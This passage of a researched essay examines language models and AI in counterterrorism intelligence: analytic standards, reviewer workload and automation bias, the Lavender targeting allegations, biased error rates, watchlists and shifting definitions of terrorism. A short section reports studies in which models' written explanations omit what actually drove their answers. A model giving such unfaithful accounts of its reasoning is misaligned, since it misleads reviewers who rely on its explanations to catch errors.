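Nicholas Clark, a statistician and retired colonel who served as an intelligence officer with American special operations units, argued in 2025 that language models have a narrow use in counterterrorism. Writing in CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, he said they could help with routine paragraphs in orders and, above all, with turning raw information into structured data. But he thought they distracted from what analysts most need, which is good data and training in probability.

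One of his examples was a Google search for the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cat". Google's AI tool replied that it contained every letter of the alphabet. That is true of the familiar version, which ends in "dog", but the sentence the user typed has no D or G. The best models now make such simple mistakes much less often. Epoch's tests include a subtler error of the same kind, in which the model had evidence of the faulty token limit but wrote up the more usual explanation.

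Clark's most important objection is that the models do not quantify how certain their answers are, which commanders constantly ask analysts to do. This is too strong as a claim about the technology, because a model calculates a probability for every token and can state a confidence when asked. *From Unreliable to Usable* uses a third method, running the model many times and counting how often it gives the same answer.

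A model's confidence needs to be well calibrated, meaning that the model is right nine times out of ten when its stated confidence is 90 per cent. Repeated runs can reveal an answer the model reached by luck, but if the model misreads the German idiom every time, ten runs will agree on the wrong translation. Analysts can measure calibration on translations, where an expert knows the answer, but they can hardly measure it on whether a suspect intends to attack. Clark is therefore right about the judgements that matter most.

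He also worries that staff will lose skills. He cites an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with Google or with no help. The ChatGPT group showed the least brain engagement and copied and pasted more as time went on. Nobody has shown the same effect in trained analysts over years of work, but the concern is reasonable, because an analyst who has never read a suspect's messages in full will find it hard to tell when a summary of them is wrong.

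In Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Endeavor in Counterterrorism* (2026), the terrorism scholar Rohan Gunaratna and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski argue for wide use of AI. They say agencies hold far more data than people can read, so machines should supply scale, speed and precision while people supply context and ethical judgement. The point about volume is sound, but the essay offers no measurements. Precision is the weakest of its three claims, since LEGION's agents reported irrelevant events and searches of whole populations flag mostly innocent people. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, the former CIA analyst Schlickenmaier warns that without radical change the agencies may become obsolete before they notice. That is a reason to experiment quickly, but it doesn't show whether any given tool is accurate.

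The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Clark recommends data work such as turning 10,000 messages into a translated, searchable list of people, dates and places, and Gunaratna and Kruglanski leave interpretation to people. Current evidence supports using models widely to translate, search and summarise, where an officer can open the original, but not yet to write the first draft of a judgement about what Harris intends, because Epoch found that the models did worse at tasks that were open-ended or called for judgement.

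### What a draft must show

American agencies already have rules for good analysis. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, which the Director of National Intelligence last revised substantially in 2015, sets nine standards for finished analysis. A companion directive on sourcing, ICD 206, provides for statements about the quality and credibility of sources. *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019) proposed ICD 203 as a starting point for AI in national security, and *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) turned the nine standards into a scorecard that rates an AI system from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each. Six of the standards apply directly to the draft about Harris.

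| Standard | What the draft would have to contain |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | A link to each message, the number of messages used, and what is known about whoever wrote them |
| Uncertainty | How likely each judgement is, and why the analyst cannot be surer |
| Assumptions | A clear statement that "pool stuff" means hydrogen peroxide only by inference |
| Alternatives | The possibility that Ken owns a pool |
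| Consistency | An explanation if yesterday's draft named a different day |
| Accuracy | Judgements that the agency can later compare with events |

The remaining standards concern relevance to the reader, logical argument and the use of graphics. With good engineering, a model can meet several of the nine standards. The scorecard's example is a summary that states how many reports it came from and links to them. Engineers can also store a note on an informant's reliability with every passage from his reports, so that retrieval brings both into the prompt.

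Uncertainty is harder for language models to express correctly. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces the directive's scale, which assigns a range of probabilities to each expression. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80 and "almost certain" 95 to 99. In everyday English, people also call a one-in-a-thousand chance unlikely, and a model trained on everyday English may do the same. A reader who knows the directive would then take that risk to be at least one in five, and might send armed police to guard against it.

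Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is, and may not state both in the same sentence. A compliant draft might read: "An attack this Saturday is very unlikely. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because the date comes only from Jonas, whom another member of the group considers unreliable." Software can check that the draft uses the approved words and keeps the two ideas in separate sentences. Checking whether events judged "very unlikely" happen 5 to 20 per cent of the time requires a long record of judgements and outcomes, and in counterterrorism there are few outcomes to check against.

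Analysts consider several explanations and discard most of them, but the finished report rarely preserves that work. Models could help preserve it. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that AI makes it practical to keep the alternatives and the weighing of sources in a log that others can search and audit. Software can save every search an agent ran and every passage it retrieved, so a supervisor could discover that nobody had searched for "pool". The log would also contain the model's explanation of why it preferred one hypothesis, but that explanation is generated text and may not accurately describe how the model arrived at its answer.

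## What human review catches and what it misses

Agencies that adopt these tools nearly always promise that a person will make the decision. The House Intelligence Committee made human oversight a condition for AI, and European officers must check every passenger match by hand before passing it on. How much this review protects people depends on how long the reviewer has, what information she can see and what happens when she disagrees with the system.

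### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a matching program flags the record of John Harris, the buyer in Leeds, for merging with File B, which belongs to the stranger with the same name and birth date. A reviewer has to accept or reject the merger.

She needs enough time to examine the two records closely, and she needs evidence that the program did not use, such as a phone number or a photograph that could tell the two men apart. If her screen shows only the fields that produced the score, she will probably make the same mistake as the program, because the names and birth dates match.

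She must also be free to reject a case. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a form and a supervisor's signature, a busy reviewer will approve doubtful cases. Finally, she needs to find out whether she was right. If nobody tells her that she merged the records of two different men, she has no reason to work differently. Counterterrorism agencies can seldom give her this feedback, because they rarely have ground truth.

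### Two hundred flags a day

A reviewer who gets 200 flags in an eight-hour day has 144 seconds for each, without breaks. If one flag in 500 is real, then over 220 working days she sees 44,000 flags, of which 88 are real, or about two a week. Somebody who clicked "no" every time would be right 99.8 per cent of the time, so an agency can't judge its reviewers by how often they are right.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe's later experiments suggest that people see just as well when targets are rare but want more evidence before they say yes, because "yes" has nearly always been the wrong answer.

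Reading a file is different from searching a picture, and some of the misses may be hasty clicks. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared in a similar task when volunteers could correct their last answer. An undo button for reviewers would be easy to try.

If the reviewer with 200 flags a day misses 30 per cent of the real cases and passes on 2 per cent of the innocent ones, she sends investigators about 62 real cases and 880 innocent people in a year. About one in 15 of her referrals is real, compared with one in 500 of the flags, so her work is useful. But she has also closed 26 real cases, and the agency may never identify them.

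### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias can make people act on a false alarm, or overlook a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested the second error in 1999 with students in a flight simulation. A computer prompted some of the students to respond to events but missed six that their gauges plainly showed. These students caught 59 per cent of the six, while students without the computer caught 97 per cent. An analyst who assumes an unflagged file is safe makes the same mistake.

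Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how people respond to advice in a military setting. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of partly hidden aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether each plane was friendly or hostile. Each person did five practice rounds and ten real ones. In most rounds, after people answered, they received advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

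People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate was about 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those who knew most. This fits the theory that a little knowledge makes people too confident in a machine. But changing an answer was often right, so these rates show how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

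*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured how often people switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice. In May 2025 the researchers gave the task from the earlier survey to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 survey respondents of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets made this mistake 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

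The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues think military training and lessons about AI may explain the cadets' resistance to bad advice, but they did not test this.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5 per cent) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right, though the researchers treat the difference as a sign of good judgement. If an agency tells trained reviewers that a tool is well tested, they may well believe it, so the agency has to be sure that it is true.

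Better tools may make the remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The same problem occurs with language models. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others, although all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course in using AI critically. An intelligence analyst checking a draft against its sources is in a similar position, but she usually can't examine her subject directly, as a doctor can.

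### Ignoring a machine that is right

In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and trusted their own mistaken judgement.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and that both groups ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. These percentages look too high. The 702 members of the public each did five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI, which makes about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. The researchers counted 1,592, close to that total, so they seem to have included people who had nothing to change because their first answer already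 agreed with the advice. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show how often people rejected correct AI advice.

In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, but GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some of the doctors may have asked it poor questions, and others probably got a good answer but preferred their own.

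Measures to reduce false alarms can increase the number of missed threats, and vice versa. If a manager reprimands staff for every innocent person they refer, staff will refer fewer people, including fewer plotters.

### Lavender

The most serious public allegations about human review concern the Israeli military's choice of targets in Gaza after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that the army had used a program of that name to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts.

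The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied much of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The Washington Post published its own investigation in December 2024, reprinted by the NZ Herald, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them unnamed.

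| | Officers who spoke to +972 | The Post's sources | The IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender did | Marked suspected militants | Scored how likely a person was to be a militant | Cross-referenced intelligence, and did not predict who was a terrorist |
| Time per target | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | Three minutes to five hours, including targets from another program | No figure |
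| Evidence required | At times, only that the target was male | Two human sources, later one, and in some cases none | An independent examination by an analyst |
| Error rate | About 10% | No figure | No figure |

These accounts are partly compatible, because the IDF described what its rules required and the officers described what people did. Tired analysts could have broken those rules. But the IDF also denied using any AI system to predict whether a person was a terrorist, which contradicts both investigations.

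The 20-second claim is the weakest. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Post's investigation, think reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. But one of the Post's sources said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. The evidence is therefore stronger for minimal checks in some periods than for 20-second checks as a general practice. No public record shows how many targets received each kind of check.

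The time available does matter. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre early in the war, and together they could have finished in under an hour. At five hours a name, they would have needed about 11 weeks of eight-hour days with no days off. A former chief of staff said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that another program, the Gospel, then generated 100 a day.

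The error rate reportedly came from a random sample of Lavender's output. According to Ynet, unnamed sources said that the intelligence unit checked the sample, found that 90 per cent of the predictions were right and then approved Lavender's wide use. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. That estimate also depends on what the checkers counted as right. One soldier told the Post that colleagues were concerned that nobody was confirming whether the people flagged were still active militants.

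In October 2026 the IDF responded to *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Shor. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) quotes its statement that AI "has never independently selected targets" and that commanders decide whether to strike. The IDF added that the film's interviewees mostly knew only the early intelligence stages of a longer process. That is a fair point about what they could have seen, but it answers the allegation about identification only if someone at a later stage rechecked whether a target was a militant, and the statement doesn't mention such a check. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in a +972 opinion piece, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, that a signature on each strike means little when officers approve targets in seconds.

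Lavender is a poor guide to how often intelligence reviewers make mistakes in peacetime. Gaza was a war zone where commanders wanted targets quickly and, according to these accounts, knowingly accepted errors. The IDF was also looking for members of a large armed organisation, who are far more common in Gaza than plotters are in Britain, so a program that was right nine times out of ten there would be right much less often in Britain. Someone wrongly flagged in Britain may face surveillance or arrest, but there are usually further checks before they lose their liberty, and a court can release them.

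The ease with which managers can weaken a review does carry over. By the Post's account, the rule dropped from two human sources to one. That required no change to the software and no automation bias, since reviewers were following the procedure they had.

The Post also reported that ordinary intelligence reports for senior commanders did not distinguish algorithms' findings from people's, although analysts could open a finding to see what it was based on. A commander who doesn't know that a finding came from an algorithm has no reason to ask about its error rate. Two former senior commanders blamed the emphasis on technology for weakening a culture in which junior analysts could warn top commanders directly. Before 7 October, an experienced analyst found Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel but could not get a meeting with her unit's top commanders in time.

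### Can she trust the model's reasons?

A reviewer with two minutes may read the model's explanation instead of the file. Language models can write out their reasoning step by step, and a wrong fact in an explanation can quickly expose an error. A sensible explanation is less reassuring, because it may leave out what influenced the model's answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

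Those models are old, but newer ones increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to a December 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. A reviewer should therefore treat the written reasoning as a list of claims to check against the original messages. Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They cite a 2025 review in which the measures that worked best made people check the answer for themselves.

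### Ways to improve review

#### Hidden test cases

Airports add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tell the screener immediately afterwards. An agency could do the same with invented files. If it adds four a day to the reviewer's 200, about one file in 46 calls for a "yes", instead of one in 500. Over a year she handles 880 tests, enough to measure a miss rate of 30 per cent to within about three points. The agency can't measure her miss rate from the year's 88 real cases, because it doesn't know which ones she missed.

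Wolfe's experiments offer some support. Most of his attempts to make people more alert to rare targets failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback kept them alert when targets became rare again. Nobody has published a similar test with intelligence files. A convincing file is also harder to invent than a convincing picture of a gun, and the agency must keep invented files out of its real databases, where a matching program could attach one to a real person.

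#### A second reader

Adding a second reader can reduce misses if either reader can pass a case on, or false alarms if both must agree. The table uses the same 44,000 flags, on the assumption that each reader independently misses 30 per cent of real cases and wrongly passes on 2 per cent of innocent people.

| Who must say yes | Real cases passed on, of 88 | Innocent people passed on |
|---|---|---|
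| One reader alone | 62 | about 880 |
| Either of two readers | 80 | about 1,740 |
| Both readers | 43 | about 18 |

Real readers are less independent than this, because they find the same files difficult, and a second reader who can see the first one's answer may simply agree with it. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where cases are also rare. A 2008 review by Paul Taylor and Henry Potts found that adding a second reader, with disagreements settled by discussion or a third opinion, raised the odds of detecting a cancer by about 8 per cent and lowered the odds of recalling a woman for more tests by about 6 per cent. Because this gain is modest and takes roughly twice the reading time, a second reader makes most sense for the few decisions that do most harm if they are wrong, such as adding someone to a watchlist.

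#### Her own answer first

An agency can have the analyst record her judgement before she sees the machine's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar measures on 199 people choosing ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. The measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it, and participants liked them least.

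Everyone in the aircraft experiments also answered before seeing the advice, but members of the public still switched to the wrong answer about 18 per cent of the time when the advice was wrong. Because nobody saw the advice first, the experiments can't show how much answering first helped.

In triage, the analyst also knows that the program flagged the file she is reading, which could influence her judgment. The agency could mix in some files that the program did not flag, without telling her which. This would also turn up some of the cases the program missed, but reviewing the extra files would take up some of the time the program was meant to save.

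### Who is responsible

When the reviewer merges John Harris with the stranger in File B, the decision is recorded under her name. She deserves blame if she could see the phone numbers and had time to compare them but didn't. If she had 144 seconds and a screen showing only the fields that misled the program, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the quota and designed the screen. The official who chose the threshold without testing it is also partly responsible, as is a vendor that hid where its data came from.

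When senior people write procedures telling staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute the resulting errors to those senior people and not to the operator's bias. Often, though, the operator takes the blame for a system she had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

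The law may also require a human check, but that doesn't settle who was at fault when the check failed. An investigator needs to know what the reviewer saw, how long she had, how many flags she handled that day, and how often she or her colleagues had overruled the program before. Outsiders can rarely find this out. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) concluded that intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret, and that Britain exempts its agencies from many of the rules that govern others. If the agency has kept no record of these details, the only firm evidence will be the reviewer's name on the approval.

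## Unequal errors across groups

A program that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent people overall may flag 5 per cent of those in one community and hardly anyone else. Such gaps can come from its training data, the features it uses, its lower accuracy on certain faces or languages, or a government's decision about who counts as a terrorist.

### Records of where agencies looked

Suppose two groups of 100,000 people each contain ten plotters a year. An agency has twelve teams, and each finds one plotter a year in the group it watches. Because of an old case, eight teams watch group A and four watch group B, so they find eight plotters in A and four in B.

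A program trained on these results will rate A as twice as dangerous, because its data count only the plotters whom teams found. If managers assign teams in proportion to its scores, they will keep eight on A and four on B indefinitely, and each year's results will seem to confirm that split. If they instead move two teams a year to the group that looks worse, the gap will grow.

| Year | Teams on A | Teams on B | Found in A, of 10 | Found in B, of 10 | What the records suggest |
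|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | A is twice as dangerous |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | A is five times as dangerous |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 | All the danger is in A |

By the third year the agency finds ten plotters instead of twelve, and B's ten plotters have clean records because nobody is watching them. Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that predictive policing software can get stuck this way when it learns only from the crimes that patrols discover.

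Dividing the number of plotters found by the effort spent would have exposed the mistake at the start, since each team found one plotter whichever group it watched. Real agencies can't measure effort as precisely, but they can assign some staff to cases chosen at random rather than by score.

Heavier surveillance also produces more false alarms. Pollanen compares two districts of 100,000 innocent people, in which a system checks 100 signs and flags anyone who matches at least three. Each sign has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching a given person in the lightly watched district and a 2 per cent chance in the heavily watched one. The system wrongly flags about 1,400 people in the first district and 32,300 in the second, so a fourfold difference in the chance of a match produces about 23 times as many false alarms.

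Raising the threshold to six cuts false alarms to about 1,700 in the heavily watched district and one or two in the other, so nearly everyone wrongly flagged lives in the same district. Pollanen concludes that only equal surveillance can bring equal outcomes. Separate thresholds of six and three would come fairly close, with about 1,700 and 1,400 false alarms, but a plotter in the heavily watched district could then match five signs without being flagged.

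### Stand-ins for religion and ethnicity

Engineers can delete religion and ethnicity from the data, but other features often indicate them. Suppose a community makes up 5 per cent of a country's population, and 60 per cent of its members visit relatives in a particular foreign country each year, compared with 1 per cent of everyone else. About three-quarters of the travellers then belong to that community. A program that raises a person's risk score for making the trip will raise the scores of most of the community and almost nobody else. Language, money transfers and first names can have the same effect.

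Some of these features are still relevant. For example, a trip to a region where a terrorist group trains recruits raises the odds that the traveler is a plotter. A useful feature separates plotters from other people in the same community. If nearly all the known cases come from one community, there may be too few comparisons to tell whether a feature does this.

The EU directive on airline passengers bans search criteria based on race, religion or political opinion. In 2022 the EU's highest court extended the ban to criteria that look neutral but put such groups at a particular disadvantage. Outsiders can check for such criteria only if they can see them. *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024), submitted to the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, objects that the Department of Homeland Security assesses travellers with secret "targeting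 rules", which can lead to long detentions at the border and unexplained visa refusals. It treats these rules as a risk whether or not they involve AI.

### Faces and languages that software reads badly

In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, tested 189 face recognition programs on about 18 million photographs. When comparing pairs of photographs, the programs typically produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Several programs developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training photographs affect the gap. Some of the programs that search a database for a face had no detectable gap.

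These factors matter a great deal in a large gallery. If a program's false match rate is usually one in a billion but 100 times higher for one group, a search for a member of that group among ten million others from the same group has a 63 per cent chance of producing a false match, rather than 1 per cent.

NIST's continuing test lists each program's false match rates by age, sex and region of birth, so buyers can check them before choosing. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the program that police use to search custody photographs, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the gallery produced a false candidate in 0.04 per cent of cases for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people, 5.5 per cent for Black people overall and 9.9 per cent for Black women.

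Translation errors can also lead to an arrest. In 2017 a Palestinian builder posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him and held him for several hours. According to the newspaper Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest.

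According to internal Facebook documents that Politico reported on in 2021, the company's program for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77 per cent of the time. This presumably means that 77 per cent of the Arabic posts it deleted were harmless, a precision of 23 per cent.

Language models have since improved a lot. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 answered about 90 per cent of questions correctly on an exam translated into Arabic, and about 81 per cent on the same exam in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. Newer models probably do better. But the translators used formal Arabic, while suspects write to their friends in dialect, often in Latin letters with numerals for sounds those letters lack. An agency should test a model on such messages.

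Models can also associate a group's name with danger. In 2021 Abubakar Abid and colleagues had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, complete a sentence that began "Two Muslims walked into a", and 66 of 100 completions involved violence. Developers have since trained models to avoid such answers, but that may not remove the association. The ACLU and Brennan Center cite a 2024 study of five models in which methods for reducing racist bias left subtler forms, such as linking speakers of African American English with crime.

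### Who is on the American watchlist

The American watchlist held about 120,000 people when it began in December 2003 and about 2 million by the end of 2023, according to CBS News (2023). PCLOB later counted more than one million, including about 6,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. The government does not publish a breakdown of the list by religion or ethnicity.

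The best outside evidence comes from a 2019 copy of the US watchlist that an airline accidentally left on the public internet. The Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights group, obtained it from a hacker and gave it to statistical experts. According to CAIR's report, as quoted by the civil liberties website Papers, Please! (2023), the experts estimated that more than 98 per cent of about 1.5 million entries identified Muslims. More than 350,000 entries included some spelling of Mohamed, Ali or Mahmoud.

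That estimate is based on names, and one person can have several entries under different spellings. It also doesn't show how many of the people are innocent. Most people on the list are foreigners with no known connection to the United States, and the agencies that built it concentrated on al-Qaeda and Islamic State. But the estimate does show who is likely to be wrongly matched. If 1,000 entries had the same full name as an innocent traveller, the chance that at least one also had his birth date would be about 5 per cent. If only one entry had his name, the chance would be 0.005 per cent.

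*Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) counted roughly 20,000 complaints from American citizens and residents between December 2021 and September 2023, of which only 289 concerned the watchlist. The report is by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 21 of the 289 cases, officials had mistaken the traveller for somebody on the list. The other 268 people were on it. Officials removed 88 of them, moved nine to a less restrictive category and left 171 where they were.

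More than a third of the listed people who complained got some relief. This isn't the error rate for the whole list, because people with a good case are more likely to complain, and officials may originally have been right to list some of those who got relief. Most people on the list never learn they are on it, so they can't complain. Of nine people who asked why they were on the No Fly List, one had moved to a lower category by the end of the period and eight were still waiting.

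GAO describes several ways people can wrongly stay on the watchlist. Information against them can turn out to be false, or they can cut their ties with a suspect. Officials can also put an innocent traveller's details into a suspect's record, as a program would if it merged the records of two people with the same name. Some people are listed without meeting the usual standard of reasonable suspicion because they are associated with a known or suspected terrorist.

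The government has struggled for years to clear old entries from the terrorism watchlist. In 2009 the Justice Department's inspector general found one person still on the list almost five years after the FBI had closed the case, and more than 50,000 records with no explanation, according to the ACLU's *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist*. In 2023 officials admitted that some people should probably come off the list but said they lacked the staff to check every file regularly, according to Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023). House Homeland Security Committee Democrats have proposed a bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security to check its nominations for errors and report the number of corrections each year. The report would count Americans separately from foreigners but wouldn't show whether errors fall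 more heavily on one religion or ethnic group.

### New definitions of terrorism

A government can also change who is on the list by redefining terrorism. In 2025 the Trump administration began designating Latin American cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organisations. WFTV's *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America* (2026) lists 21 of them. The State Department designated 18 groups worldwide in the decade before Trump's second term, according to the military news site Task & Purpose.

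NCTC added more than 21,000 cartel members and associates to its classified database within the first month of this work, according to a government press release, *NCTC Supports Law Enforcement, Disrupts FTO-Designated Cartels and Gangs* (2025). Officials told Fox News that by the end of the year they had added more than 85,000 people and denied more than 10,000 entry to the country. An official said that fewer than five "traditional terrorists" had tried to enter. Almost all of the 10,000 therefore counted as terrorists only under the new definition.

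The official said that the designations let counterterrorism staff use the intelligence agencies' tools, and that previously officials had to wait for cartel members to enter and commit another crime. He also said that cartels had been killing 100,000 Americans a year with fentanyl. That figure is too high, because deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, peaked at roughly 75,000 a year. "Associate" is a loose word. A shopkeeper who makes regular protection payments to a gang is connected to it, and analysts can't tell him from a member by link analysis alone.

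Broadening the definition of a terrorist can also make a program look better than it is. The invented classifier searched 50 million people for 500 plotters, and 0.09 per cent of its flags were correct. If the government counted another 50,000 people as terrorists and the program also flagged 90 per cent of them, the share of correct flags would rise to about 8 per cent, even though the program had found no more of the plotters. An agency should report its results separately for each kind of threat.

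The White House went further in its May 2026 counterterrorism strategy, which lists violent left-wing extremists as a main threat alongside cartels and Islamist groups. MP-IDSA's *The 2026 US Counterterrorism Strategy* notes that the 2011 and 2018 strategies centred on al-Qaeda and Islamic State. The Washington Times quotes the new strategy as giving priority to identifying "violent secular political groups whose ideology is anti-American, radically pro-transgender and anarchist".

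The government has some evidence for its concern about left-wing violence. In September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and Trump signed a memorandum on domestic terrorism two weeks later. That month Byman and Riley McCabe of CSIS reported that left-wing attacks and plots had outnumbered far-right ones in the first half of 2025, for the first time in more than 30 years. By their count, right-wing attacks killed 112 people over the previous decade, jihadist attacks 82 and left-wing attacks 13.

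The strategy doesn't mention the far right, and Sebastian Gorka, the White House counterterrorism director, answered "No" when an interviewer asked whether the far right posed a terrorist threat, according to Lawfare. If engineers left the far right out of their definition of terrorism, they would label far-right attackers as innocent in the training data, and the program would learn to give similar people low scores. The test results would not show the problem, because nobody would count those attackers as misses.

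Critics fear that the government will use the wider definition against its opponents, although the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that the strategy repeatedly says nobody should "weaponize" counterterrorism for partisan ends. In *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists*, Shamsi (2025) argues for the ACLU that the September 2025 memorandum shows how easily the word "terrorism" can be manipulated politically. *Enemies of the State*, a report by Jindia and Benavidez (2026) for the advocacy group Free Press, acknowledges that the memorandum creates no new powers but objects that it treats ordinary activities, such as texting friends or sharing leaflets about constitutional rights, as evidence of terrorism.

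A foreign connection gives the government a legal advantage because NCTC may not handle purely domestic terrorism. *Trump Administration Linking Its Domestic Enemies to Foreign Terrorists* (Patel, 2026) warns that false claims of such connections could let the government use tools meant for Islamic State against its critics at home. *Trump Goes After Anonymous Email Provider in Italy* (Sledge, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the administration designated a collective that provides anonymous email. If analysts started a link analysis from the provider, every customer would be one step from a terrorist organisation, including people who only wanted a private email address.

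### Reviewing visa holders' posts

In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of support for Hamas and other designated groups. Officials called the programme "Catch and Revoke". Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that a visa is a privilege, and American law already allows the government to exclude foreigners who endorse terrorism. In August the department said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year, 200 to 300 of them for supporting terrorism. Those figures do not show how many cases began with the software.

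Here the label records someone's opinion of a post rather than whether a plot existed. Somebody who posts a picture of a Hamas leader may be praising him, reporting his death or mocking him. If two careful officers disagree about the post, engineers have no correct answer to test the program against.

The labels can also come from people with a political cause. In a lawsuit over the government's treatment of pro-Palestinian students, an immigration official testified in July 2025 that analysts had reviewed more than 5,000 names, largely from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles critics of Israel. The analysts did this review themselves, but a program trained on their decisions would learn the views of the website's creators about who supports terrorism. In September the judge, William Young, ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreigners for their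 political speech.

According to the ACLU and Brennan Center, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found that earlier social media checks had "very little impact" on how accurately officials screened visa applicants for terrorists. The two groups also describe a teenager in Wichita, Kansas, whom police arrested in 2020 for sharing a threatening message that he had posted to warn people.

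### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

An agency that wants to treat two groups equally can equalize the false-positive rate, so that an innocent person is equally likely to be flagged in either group, or precision, so that a flag is equally likely to be right in either group. When base rates differ between the groups, it usually can't do both.

In this invented example, shopkeepers and others have referred 10,000 people from each of two groups. Group A has 200 real cases and group B has 50, and the program finds 80 per cent of the real cases in each group.

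| | Group A | Group B, same false-positive rate | Group B, same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 160 of 200 | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Innocent people flagged | 196 | 199 | 49 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
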